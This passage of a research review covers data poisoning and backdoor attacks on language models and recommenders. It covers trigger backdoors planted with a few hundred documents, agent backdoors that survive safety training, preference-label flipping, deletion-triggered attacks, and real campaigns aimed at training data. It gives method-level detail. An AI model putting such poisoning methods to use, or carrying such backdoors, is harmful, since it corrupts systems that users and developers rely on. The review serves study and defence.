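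At every model size tested, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, while 100 never worked. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The malicious documents combined ordinary text, the trigger and random tokens, and nobody optimised them. The figure of 250 is therefore only an upper bound on the number of documents this behaviour requires. An attacker who designed each document carefully might need fewer than 100, and no known method gives a useful lower bound.

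The number of fake restaurant reviews an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of genuine ones, because genuine reviews are evidence about the same average the attacker wants to move. Clean text that never contains the trigger, by contrast, gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. Similarly, on the news site, if no politics reader has seen an article, one fake click from a politics reader changes the estimate for that group by the same amount whether ten sports fans have seen it or a million. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

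The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, where developers adapt a trained model with a smaller dataset. An attacker needed nearly the same number to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later safety training. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then used only clean data, including examples of safe behaviour, to train the models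 into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker's goal was to make the agent issue a particular harmful command.

With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived later training. When the trigger was a type of text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. This rate was 92.0% after the first stage of later training, so the remaining stages, including one on safety preferences, barely changed it. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's final rate was only 10.5%. The smallest model's final rates were 13.1% with the natural trigger and 2.1% with the rare string.

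However, 0.1% of this text is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. So 250 documents may be far too few for a backdoor that must survive later training and produce a specific action. Because the two studies used different behaviours, triggers and documents, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the later training.

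Neither study tested data filtering. If 250 malicious documents are enough, an attack that uses 2,500 still succeeds when a filter catches 90% of them. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) considered a defender who finds only part of the poison. Removing that part and retraining the model from scratch eliminated only 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the new model learned the same trigger from the undiscovered records. A method that modified the trained model, rather than retraining from scratch, eliminated 93.72%.

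### Flipping comparisons and fabricating them

Attackers can also poison preference data, the comparisons between two answers that developers use to tune language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. A malicious annotator can flip labels, and someone with more access can add fabricated comparisons.

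Finding a set of flips that produces an exact target model is NP-hard in general, as Yang and colleagues showed. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, found a convex problem close to it. Suppose the reward model computes a weighted sum of fixed features, and let dᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who preferred the first answer, training ends at weights w that satisfy

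Σdᵢ(σ(dᵢᵀw) − pᵢ) = 0,

where σ(dᵢᵀw) is the share the model predicts. There is no formula for w. But the attacker already knows the weights w† that training should produce, and once these are in the equation, every σ term is a constant. The attacker then has to

minimise the total change in the pᵢ subject to Σdᵢpᵢ = Σdᵢσ(dᵢᵀw†) and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1.

The constraints are linear in the labels. Fixing the goal simplified the attack on batch reinforcement learning in the same way.

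Many sets of labels can satisfy this equation, so the attacker can look for the set that needs the fewest flips. With a single feature, for example, flipping one comparison with d = 2 has the same effect as flipping two with d = 1. There is one equation per feature, so the attacker has the most freedom when comparisons far outnumber features.

Real labels are discrete, so the attacker has to round the relaxed solution. The sorting shortcut used for clicks doesn't work with this many equations.

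Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, their method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% for three models with up to 13 billion parameters. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, it reduced the number by 20% to 30%, but the attack also became weaker. For the smallest model, answers grew by 27% instead of 55%. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, where the features outnumbered the training examples, the method did not reduce the number of flips.

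The weaker results aren't surprising, since the theory assumes fixed features and training a whole language model changes them. Several reward functions may then fit the flipped labels equally well, so the attacker can't be sure which one training will find. Solving the convex problem still suggests smaller attacks, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to succeed or to be the smallest attack.

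Adding comparisons has its own theory. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive bounds on how many fabricated comparisons an attacker needs. For DPO, a short calculation shows where the lower bound comes from. Let w₀ be the model's weights before this training, λ the strength of a penalty for moving away from them, and zᵢ a measure of how much more the target model favours the answer marked as better in comparison i than the original model did. If training ends exactly at the target weights w†, then

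λ‖w† − w₀‖² = Σ zᵢ/(1 + e^{zᵢ}).

Each term on the right is at most about 0.28, however extreme the comparison. So with λ = 1 and a distance of 10 between w₀ and w†, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs at least 360 comparisons. If the attacker can produce any feature difference they choose, 360 are also enough.

Genuine comparisons can greatly increase the number of fabricated comparisons an attacker needs, because their terms can be very negative. A genuine comparison with z = −5 contributes −4.97, and offsetting it takes at least 18 fabricated comparisons. Flipping its label instead changes the term to +0.03, so one flip can replace 18 additions. However, an attacker who can only flip labels may be unable to reach the target.

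Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to existing data. The upper bound grows with the number of genuine comparisons, while the lower bound falls because the genuine data might already favour the target. With 1,000 genuine comparisons in the example above, the lower bound is too low to be useful. They obtain the lower bound by requiring weights within a set distance of the target's instead of similar behaviour, which makes the problem convex and lets them solve it exactly.

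Their bounds also suggest that DPO is harder to poison than RLHF when the target is far from the original model. These bounds apply to models with fixed features and an attacker who knows everything about the learner. The attacker must also be able to write an answer whose features differ from another's by any chosen amount, which may be impossible with real text.

### Hiding an attack until a deletion request

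An outsider usually can't delete records from a company's training data. But privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people request the deletion of their own data, and companies may also have to remove its influence from trained models. Methods for removing that influence are called machine unlearning, and the simplest is to delete the records and retrain from scratch.

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can use deletion requests to trigger an attack. The attacker first inserts two groups of records, one harmful and one that cancels the harm, so the trained model behaves normally. Later the attacker asks the company to delete the second group, and the harm appears.

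In the news site example, article A scores 0.20 for politics readers and article B scores 0.18. The attacker invents four politics readers who saw B, one who clicked and three who didn't. B's score becomes 3/29 + 0.5/√29 ≈ 0.196, so politics readers still get A, and someone checking the site's recommendations would notice no change. The attacker then asks the site to delete the three non-clicks. When the site does so, B's score rises to 0.213 and it takes first place.

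Di and colleagues tried to make an image classifier mislabel one chosen image. They describe the bilevel problem of choosing both groups of records as computationally intractable. They instead adjust the inserted images so that training on them pushes the model in roughly the direction the attacker wants, calculated at one fixed set of parameters. The images keep their correct labels and look almost unchanged.

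On a linear classifier that separated animals from machines, the harmful images worked in 70% of ten trials, and the masking images then hid the effect every time. With larger changes to the images, the harmful images worked in every trial, but masking succeeded in only 70%. The harmful and masking images together made up 0.6% of the training data. Masking succeeded at least 70% of the time on four neural network designs and only about 30% of the time on two others. On two harder sets of photographs, the harmful images worked in at most half of the trials, even though the attacker altered about 13% of the training data.

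These experiments are small, with three to ten trials each. But an attacker who can test attacks before submitting one doesn't need a reliable method. If an attack works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, and the attacker can submit only the version that worked.

The 2022 attack needed gradients from a trained model. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares both groups of records without access to the company's model. Some other attacks mislabel records or ask the company to delete data that the attacker never submitted, and a careful company could catch either. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker keeps every label correct and requests deletion only of records that the attacker contributed. To design these records, the attacker simulates training and unlearning on a substitute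 model. On two image datasets, the resulting backdoor was less active before the deletion and more active afterwards than the backdoors from the attacks used for comparison.

### Choosing which records to delete

An attacker may also be able to damage a model with deletion requests alone. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, tested this on language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. One goal of the attack was to make a model give a wrong answer with reasoning that seems to support it.

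Choosing which records to delete is a combinatorial problem, and the effect of each choice depends on the result of the unlearning step. Chen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choices with weights between 0 and 1 and look for records whose combined influence moves the model in the direction the attacker wants. A further simplification reduces the problem to a sum with one term per record, so for a fixed number of deletions the attacker can take the records with the highest scores. These scores are much like the influence scores of Broderick and colleagues and also ignore interactions between records.

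The chosen deletions did more damage than random ones. In a test of Mistral-7B's ability to generate text, they destroyed almost all of its performance on the targeted examples, whereas random deletions destroyed about 38%. The company in these experiments uses fast approximate methods instead of retraining the model, and some of these methods push the model away from the records it is supposed to forget. With both chosen and random deletions, some of the harm therefore comes from the unlearning method itself, and retraining without the same records might do much less.

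Approximate unlearning can also let the attacker request the deletion of altered records that were never in the training data, if the company doesn't check requests against that data. In a bandit, this would be like subtracting xxᵀ from V for a visit that never happened. Such requests were more harmful than genuine deletions. In one test with a request equal to 5% of the training data, they succeeded three times as often as requests with random alterations. Each test had only 20 target examples.

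Checking that the records exist would stop these false requests but not the masking attacks, in which every record is real and belongs to the person asking. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) warns that inspecting the submitted records may not reveal a stealthy attack. It proposes that people supply only a name or similar identifier, and that the company work out what the model must forget. Deletion also creates a privacy risk, because someone who can compare a model before and after unlearning may be able to reconstruct the deleted data (*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, 2026).

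### Clean data that makes poison stronger

In the masking attacks, extra records cancel the poison's effect, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that extra clean records can also activate the poison.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A model can sometimes pick up a trait from another copy of itself through data that seem unrelated to the trait. This is called subliminal learning. The researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these exchanges, and it never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 number lists that a copy without the German instruction had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered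 in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were poisoned.

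The effect also appeared without subliminal learning. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers after learning to cheat on simple tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
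| A small image classifier reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the third experiment, the clean examples replaced poisoned ones, so about 190 examples of cheating had a larger effect than 970. The trigger was an instruction that explicitly asked the model to cheat. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training so that a model won't cheat when nobody asks it to. Without the instruction, the misalignment rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

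Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, so it can also occur in a bandit's log. Suppose each context has two numbers, one for the task and one for the trigger, with λ = 1 and no exploration bonus. An attacker inserts ten records with context (2, 1) and a click, and wants a high estimate at context (0, 1), where only the trigger is present. The two numbers always occur together in these records, so the learner can't separate their effects. The ridge penalty gives more weight to the larger number, and the weights are 0.39 for the task and 0.20 for the trigger. Now add ten honest records with context (2, 0) and no click. The task alone earns no clicks in these records, so its weight falls to 0.04 and the trigger's rises to 0.84. The estimate at (0, 1) equals the trigger's weight, so it exceeds a rival article's estimate of 0.5 only when the honest records are included.

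As the number of honest records of this kind grows without limit, the trigger's weight approaches n/(n + 1), where n is the number of fabricated records. This limit depends only on how many records the attacker inserts, much like the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found. The similarity is suggestive, but fitting a two-number regression is very different from pretraining a language model.

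The clean data has to provide the right contrast. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. In the cheating experiment, one set of general instructions raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%, while mathematics problems left it at 6.0%. Earlier research on subliminal learning without a trigger found the opposite effect, with the trait hardly transferring when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased model.

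A developer therefore can't always judge a batch of data by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. The 5,000 poisoned lists and the 100,000 clean ones would each pass this test separately. An attacker who can insert both achieves a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, and an attacker who can insert only the poisoned lists may find that the developer's own data provides the contrast. Deletions are just as hard to judge alone. Removing the clean lists before training would disable the backdoor, whereas removing the masking images of Di and colleagues activates their attack.

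This shows that an insertion doesn't have a fixed strength that a researcher can measure once and then add to the effects of other changes. It is still true that giving an attacker an extra power never makes the smallest successful attack larger. The bandit formulas don't rely on a fixed strength, since they always use the whole log. With language models, researchers may be tempted to assume one because testing each combination requires another training run.

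How often this happens in practice is unknown. The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. Most experiments used the same name as the trigger, and none tested later safety training. The results also depended on the training algorithm. With a simpler one, the second language model, Gemma-3-4b-it, never learned to answer in German from the number lists. That model could also learn the trait from poisoned lists alone if it was trained on about 50,000 of them.

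One possible defence is to remove whatever distinguishes one source of data from another, such as names, templates or tags, before mixing the sources. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. But they knew what the trigger was, and they haven't tested the method against an attacker who chooses a trigger the developer doesn't think to remove.

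## What attackers of deployed systems can change

In most of the experiments, researchers gave their attackers whatever access the attack required, but real attackers have to get it themselves. Anyone who can open an account on a site can usually insert records, and whoever controls a web page can change what crawlers copy from it. Outsiders can make companies delete some records by filing complaints. Rewriting rewards or contexts that a site has already logged usually requires an employee's access or a compromised device.

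### Fake reviews

Review sites give an idea of how often people try to insert false records. Google Maps published more than 1 billion reviews in 2025 and blocked or removed over 292 million for breaking its rules, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). Some of those reviews may have broken rules unrelated to manipulation. Google Maps also removed over 13 million fake business profiles. *Tripadvisor's Unveils Findings From Its 2025 Transparency Report* (Loyalty360) gives a narrower count of 2.7 million fraudulent reviews that Tripadvisor removed in 2024, often from businesses trying to improve their own ranking.

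Both companies can count only the fake reviews they caught. The ones they missed are among the published reviews, and these figures don't measure how far those reviews shifted ratings or recommendations.

When Google detects a sudden spike in spam reviews of a business, it removes the fakes and pauses new reviews for that business. This would interrupt the large single batches of fake data that Zeng and colleagues model, but perhaps not the small, spaced-out batches they propose as an alternative.

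A fake visitor to the news site has less freedom than a fake reviewer, because a visitor can click only on the article the site shows. To promote article B, the attacker may first have to send visitors who ignore article A until A's score drops and the site tries B.

### Web pages written for crawlers

Anyone can publish web pages and hope that a developer trains a model on them. The largest suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites, and many researchers conclude that the articles are meant for AI systems. That is a reasonable guess,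 but an unsuccessful propaganda site would also have few readers.

Other groups state their intentions openly. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking site owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages so that crawlers would collect the code. The project wrote on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). It was unclear at the time how many site owners would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

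For a page to influence a model through training, a crawler has to copy it, the developer has to keep it, and the model has to learn something from it. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for evidence of each step. It first searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The archived pages that DFRLab checked from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, contained no article text because Glassbridge sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run.

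DFRLab then gave Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base the first sentence of an article to see whether it would reproduce the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, another propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this to mean that Meta didn't train on everything in the archive. That may be right, but models don't memorise everything they are trained on, so the test can't prove that a page was left out. Reciting an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that the model would repeat the article's claims when someone asks about Ukraine.

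The test also can't measure the Pravda network's own influence, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab still expects the articles to skew future models, and cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. The archive holds 160 times that many Pravda pages. But Pravda's articles, unlike the backdoor's trigger, compete with other sites' articles on the same subjects, so a fixed number of them may not be enough.

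Attackers face the least competition on topics that reliable sources have hardly covered, known as data voids. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested four chatbots and found little evidence that Russian outlets had deliberately groomed them. It suggested data voids as another explanation for the chatbots' false answers. Earlier in 2025, the company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the false claims about a third of the time. Both results could be correct, since a chatbot's error rate depends heavily on the questions asked.

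Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a false answer doesn't show that anyone poisoned the training data. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reported that chatbots were still citing such sources. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search, and the company that runs the chatbot could prevent this by blocking the site. The same probably applies to a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which appeared in an AI search summary on DuckDuckGo. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) attributes the story to coordinated groups that post false stories for AI systems to pick up.

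### Replacing data that a collection already includes

An attacker can sometimes change data after a dataset's creators have chosen it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to do this. The first works because many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later, and by then some of the domains have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can put a different image at the old address. The attacker can't change the caption, so this is like changing a record's context but not its reward.

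At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its approximately 400 million images, for $60 a year. To find out what an attacker could do with fewer, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. They chose images with suitable captions from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

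They also bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Their servers returned only error messages.)

The researchers then searched for domains with new owners and altered images, which would be signs that someone had already used the attack. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, a single domain had both, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they examined only a few thousand of its more than 4 million domains with altered images, so they could easily have missed an attack that used a handful of domains.

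The second method uses Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes a snapshot of the English edition twice a month. At the time of the study, the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker who makes a false edit just before then can get it into the snapshot before an editor reverses it, and about a third of reversals took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. They made no actual edits, and the calculation leaves out Wikipedia's blocks and limits on suspicious accounts, so the real figures would probably be lower. An attacker could also delete a true sentence from the snapshot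 this way.

The image attack has since become harder. According to a later version of the paper, the maintainers of six datasets have published cryptographic hashes, which act as fingerprints of the original images. The most popular download tool can now check these hashes and discard any image that has changed. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Checking hashes can reject harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress them. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A developer who required exact matches would have discarded about 60% of the available images to keep out a few malicious ones.

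### Making someone else delete records

Outsiders can rarely delete a company's records themselves, but they can sometimes force the company to do it. In Germany, for example, businesses can demand the removal of defamatory reviews. Google Maps received 930,825 defamation notices in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). The median time to act on a legal notice about Maps was less than a day, and Google handled 616,632 of these notices without human involvement. PPC Land, citing *Fast Company*, reports that businesses in Germany account for 99.97% of the reviews that Google Maps removes for defamation in the EU.

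A business in Germany can challenge a review by claiming to have no record of the reviewer as a customer, and German courts generally order the review's removal unless there is evidence to the contrary. Most removal requests use this argument, according to Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany*.

Google now shows roughly how many reviews a German business has had removed for defamation in the past year. One restaurant with an average of 4.7 stars from 3,270 reviews had lost more than 250. If 250 of those were one-star reviews, restoring them would lower the average to about 4.4. Any algorithm that ranks restaurants by average rating would use the higher number. Nobody outside Google can tell how many of the deleted reviews were honest. Some may have been fakes from competitors, and deleting those would have made the average more accurate.

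Website owners can also ask AI companies not to use their pages, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists pages crawlers should avoid. In August and September 2025, 9.5% of the million most popular websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% fully blocked OpenAI's, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Crawlers can ignore the file, however. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an August 2025 case in which the internet company Cloudflare found the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

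Removing pages that a crawler has already copied is harder. In July 2023 The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, which accounted for at least 16 million records in the archive. PPC Land reports that an investigation by *The Atlantic* later found many of them still in the archive. Common Crawl denies misleading publishers and says that its file format doesn't allow changes after publication, according to Search Engine Journal. In June 2026 a trade body for American publishers demanded that Common Crawl delete their content and stop collecting more. Common Crawl's list of sites that have opted out already included more than 900 news sites in a single entry, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

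These publishers are trying to protect their copyright, and nobody seems to have documented an attacker using opt-outs or erasure requests to steer a model yet. The attack would also be awkward, because people can usually withdraw only their own data. An attacker would first have to own data that affects the model, or insert some and later request its deletion, as in the masking attacks on unlearning.

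Opt-outs can still distort a dataset unintentionally. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a study in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If a developer respects these requests and does nothing else, the training data loses a much larger share of honest reporting than of propaganda, and a propagandist needs fewer pages to dominate a topic. Developers can compensate by paying for news articles or filtering out known propaganda sites.

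Opt-outs have already changed the data used to test models. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports removing 30.4% of the questions in an earlier version of its factual knowledge test because the answers came from websites that had restricted AI use.

### What insiders have done

In the clearest documented case of insider tampering, American prosecutors charged six people in 2020 with paying over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), the insiders suspended competitors' accounts and passed on information about Amazon's internal algorithms. The conspirators used that information to flood competitors' products with fake negative reviews. Theorists often assume that an attacker knows the victim's algorithm, and these attackers had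 bought some of that knowledge.

For a bribe of a few hundred dollars, an insider would also delete a product's negative reviews, according to Digital Commerce 360. One of the six, Hadis Nuhanovic, pleaded guilty and received a 20-month sentence in 2023. *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, quotes the U.S. attorney as saying that the group bribed employees "to remove bad reviews". Some of the conspirators also defaced competitors' product listings, according to the IRS in *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine*. The scheme therefore combined insertions, deletions and edits, though its aim was to sell more products on Amazon. It is unknown whether the scheme also changed what Amazon's recommendation models learned.

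None of this matches the reward-editing attack of Ma and colleagues. There also seems to be no documented case of an attacker changing the contexts that a visitor's device sends, as malware does in the scenario of Garcelon and colleagues. Such attacks may never have happened, or they may have gone unnoticed, because a reader who sees article B instead of article A has no reason to suspect anything, whereas a seller whose account disappears will complain to Amazon.

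An insider with enough access may not need to change the data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with the code of a model-training project because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance said the tampering had disrupted a research project but not its official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024).
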